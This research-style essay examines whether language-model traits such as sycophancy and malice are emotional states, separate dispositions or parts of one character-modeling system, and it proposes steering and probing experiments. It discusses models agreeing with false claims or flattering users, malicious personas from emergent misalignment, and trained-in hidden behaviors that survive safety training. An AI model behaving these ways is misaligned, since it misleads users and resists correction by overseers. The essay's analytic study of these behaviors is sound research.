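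A single conversation with one model can't show whether a trait is a pattern of emotional states, because with only one persona there are no differences between personas to measure. If the "loving" reading is high throughout a conversation with a grieving user, the persona may be warm or the topic may be sad, and another 10,000 tokens of the same conversation won't show which. Comparing unrelated models doesn't work either, because each has its own activation space, so a reading of 0.6 in Gemma isn't on the same scale as 0.6 in Qwen. The comparison has to be between personas in one model, or between fine-tuned copies of one model that are still similar enough for the vectors to keep their meaning.

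The readings must also reflect the assistant's own emotion, because a high average for "sad" over whole transcripts may only mean that many users were sad. Using the vectors for the current speaker's emotion, and reading them only during the assistant's replies, would avoid this.

Lu and colleagues may already have suitable data. They asked every role the same questions and collected five answers for each combination of role and question. Projecting those answers onto emotion vectors would allow the full split. But every answer was generated with a role prompt in context, and prompts strongly affect the stable share. When Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the Reddit users from fixed descriptions of their traits, 91% of the variation in its ratings was between the simulated people. The share was 29% when the prompt instead gave each person an identity that changed with the setting.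 The stable share describes a particular sample of personas and situations, so it isn't a fixed property of a direction.

### What could set the average

A model may have separate mechanisms for dispositions and states. Something in the weights would set how warm the assistant usually is, and something else would make it warmer or cooler as the conversation changes. The best reason to think so comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, where post-training made careful personas more active but left emotion activity mostly unchanged.

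The tendency to react fearfully to threats is in a model's weights, just as traits are, and a trait has to show up in the model's activity whenever it affects a reply. The more obvious argument, that traits are in the weights and emotions in the activity, is therefore weaker, because it separates dispositions from their expression whether or not emotion is involved. Stronger evidence would be weights whose removal changes the assistant's usual warmth but not its reaction to a grieving user, and other weights whose removal does the reverse.

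Sofroniew and colleagues favor a different reading, at least for emotions. They argue that a model has to represent how people feel to predict what they will write, because a frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one. In post-training, the model learns to write as the assistant, which is another character, and it reuses its existing representations of people. The argument extends to traits, since misers and spendthrifts also write differently. Emotional states and traits would then both belong to one system for modeling characters, which the model learned before post-training.

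Two findings support this. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes read emotion from base models as accurately as from instruction-tuned ones. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters can pass the characters' behavior on to the assistant. Some of the behaviors were arbitrary, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. This is good evidence that a model's representations of human characters overlap with its representation of the assistant. The arbitrary behaviors fit less well with the persona selection model, because pretraining is unlikely to have produced a persona that already had them.

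The one-system reading rules out very little. A single system could use one direction for both fear and cowardice or a separate direction for each, so no measured angle between the two directions would count against it. The reading does predict that changing an emotion should also change the assistant's character in the ways that human writing links the two. For example, a more frightened assistant should also become more evasive.

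Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that emotion representations influence what models do but argues that current models have no character for those emotions to belong to. Zare draws on Aristotle's idea of *hexis*, a stable disposition to feel and act in certain ways, and sets three conditions for it:

- Some internal variables must matter to the system's continued operation. A robot can't ignore a drained battery, whereas a language model can ignore a sentence about one.
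- Past episodes must change how the system responds later, which takes more than being able to look them up.
- The system needs a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values.

A model without these can write a grateful reply, but it doesn't go on feeling indebted to anyone. Zare's best evidence is that a model's persona is easy to change. Earlier research found that the values models express become less stable as conversations get longer, and that adding a persona vector can change a trait. Zare concludes that others control a model's persona and that nothing in the model maintains it.

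But being able to steer a trait doesn't show that the model lacks it. Alcohol and brain injuries can change a person's character, and if steering counted against traits, it would count against emotions too. Zare also cites research in which hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models survived later safety training. A behavior that resists retraining reflects a durable disposition, even if it falls far short of Aristotelian character. The term "persona vector" requires only a disposition that holds across situations, so it could be accurate even if Zare is right about character.

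The part of Zare's position about emotion is also open to doubt. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) argues that current experiments can't distinguish a state that works like a feeling from role-play, a value judgment or a representation of someone else's feeling. Zare concedes that a model could learn from human text alone how fear, anger and shame are related, and that steering wouldn't rule this out.

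Zare proposes a test for settled dispositions. An experimenter would start with two versions of a model that behave alike, one trained to have a trait and one only prompted to show it. The experimenter would push both away from the trait for a sustained period, stop, and see whether it returns in contexts that don't repeat the original prompt. If the trait returns only in the trained version, training has produced a disposition that prompting did not. If it returns equally in both, the test hasn't distinguished them.

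### Predictions for sycophancy and malice

Sycophancy and malice are useful test cases because each has a plausible emotional version and a plausible unemotional one.

| Reading | Behavior that would favor it in sycophancy | Behavior that would favor it in malice |
|---|---|---|
| The trait is a repeated emotional state | The model agrees with false claims mainly when the conversation has become warm | Harmful answers mostly follow insults and other provocation |
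| The disposition has its own mechanism | The model gives in as often in a curt exchange as in a friendly one | Polite and rude users get harmful answers equally often |
| One system models whole characters | Making the assistant anxious makes it give in when an anxious character would, such as under threat of conflict | Training on stories about spiteful people also makes the assistant hold grudges |
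| There is emotion but no settled character | Flattery follows the latest prompt and doesn't return after a sustained push away from it | Malice disappears along with the prompt or cue that set it off |

These predictions can overlap. A model might have a rule of deference that warmth strengthens. It would then give in during curt exchanges, but more often in friendly ones.

### Sycophancy as warmth or deference

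Sycophancy can take the form of agreeing with a user's mistake or praising the user, and a model can do either without the other. If a user says a sum is 5 when it is 6, a model might answer "5" without saying anything kind, or call the user fantastic and still answer "6". *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviors, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites research that found them to be mechanistically separable. Of the two, praise is more likely to reflect a warm state, and agreement is more likely to reflect a rule of deferring to the user.

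Readers of chatbot conversations make a similar distinction. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of uncritical agreement correlated at 0.34 with ratings of the chatbot's empathy, while ratings of obsequiousness had almost no correlation with empathy. The agreement and empathy ratings therefore share about 12% of their variance, and some of this overlap may arise because people see agreement as a sign of empathy.

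Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for different motives inside Gemma-2. They put the model in 948 situations with social pressure and used system prompts to make it one of three kinds of sycophant: a warm person who wants harmony, a flatterer who wants approval, or an anxious person who wants to avoid conflict. The replies were so alike that a text classifier identified the kind with only 57.8% accuracy. A probe of the model's activity identified it every time from layer 14 onward. All three kinds shared a dominant direction and differed only along weaker ones.

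The shared direction could mean that the model has a general tendency to defer, which warmth, ambition or anxiety can each trigger. But all three prompts described someone flexible, so the direction may come from that shared wording. The probe may also have detected the prompts instead of the kinds of sycophancy. It still reached 96.7% when the researchers removed the prompts and used only the situations to produce each kind of sycophancy, but it could then have detected the kind of social pressure in each situation.

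*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), an earlier, preliminary study, compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for six broad personality traits in small models. The sycophancy vector was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to emotionality. This does not rule out an emotional basis, because the emotionality scale covers fear, worry and the need for support, while enthusiasm and liveliness belong to extraversion. The result is therefore compatible with sycophancy as a cheerful state.

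The best evidence that sycophancy is a warm emotional state comes from steering. Steering models toward positive emotion made them more sycophantic, while steering them toward approval-seeking without positive emotion did not. But Llama 3.1-8B usually chose the user's political view even in a test where it could only pick an option and couldn't write anything friendly. A direct test would put the same false claim in a friendly message, a curt one and a bare quiz question, and measure the activation of the "loving" direction just before each answer. If the model agrees equally often when that activation is lower, warmth doesn't produce the agreement.

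### Malice as hostility or cold harm

Personality psychology separates two kinds of malice. In the six-trait model that Jain and colleagues used in 2025, people low in agreeableness hold grudges and anger easily when mistreated, while people low in honesty-humility manipulate others and break rules for personal gain. A friendly con artist, for example, can do serious harm without being angry. A persona vector for "evil" that averages over answers showing both kinds of malice could overlap with the emotion direction for "hostile" even if much of the malice it represents involves no anger.

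Emergent misalignment gives some support to the cold version, because training on subtly harmful advice can make a model malicious without any angry examples. But the resulting persona is also more mocking and less empathetic, so it isn't emotionally neutral. It also seems to be more than a passing role. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the evil persona recurs without being prompted, which counts against the view that models have no settled dispositions. *Story Imprinting* cites evidence that features for malicious personas already exist in the base model and help cause the misalignment, as the one-system reading would predict.

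An experimenter could distinguish hostility from cold harm by having polite and insulting users put the same practical questions, such as which cleaning products are safe to mix, to a model that fine-tuning has made malicious. Standing hostility should produce more harmful answers after insults, though it might produce some without them. Cold harm should depend more on whether a bad answer to the question could hurt someone.

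Since an emotion vector can affect behavior without showing in the tone, the experimenter should measure the "hostile" vector directly. The best place to measure it is just before the answer begins, because a description of poisoning might activate the vector by itself. The experimenter should then hold the vector at its level in the original, harmless model and see whether the harmful answers continue. If they do, the answers don't require anger, but the malice could still involve contempt or glee, so the experimenter would have to check the other emotion vectors before calling it cold.
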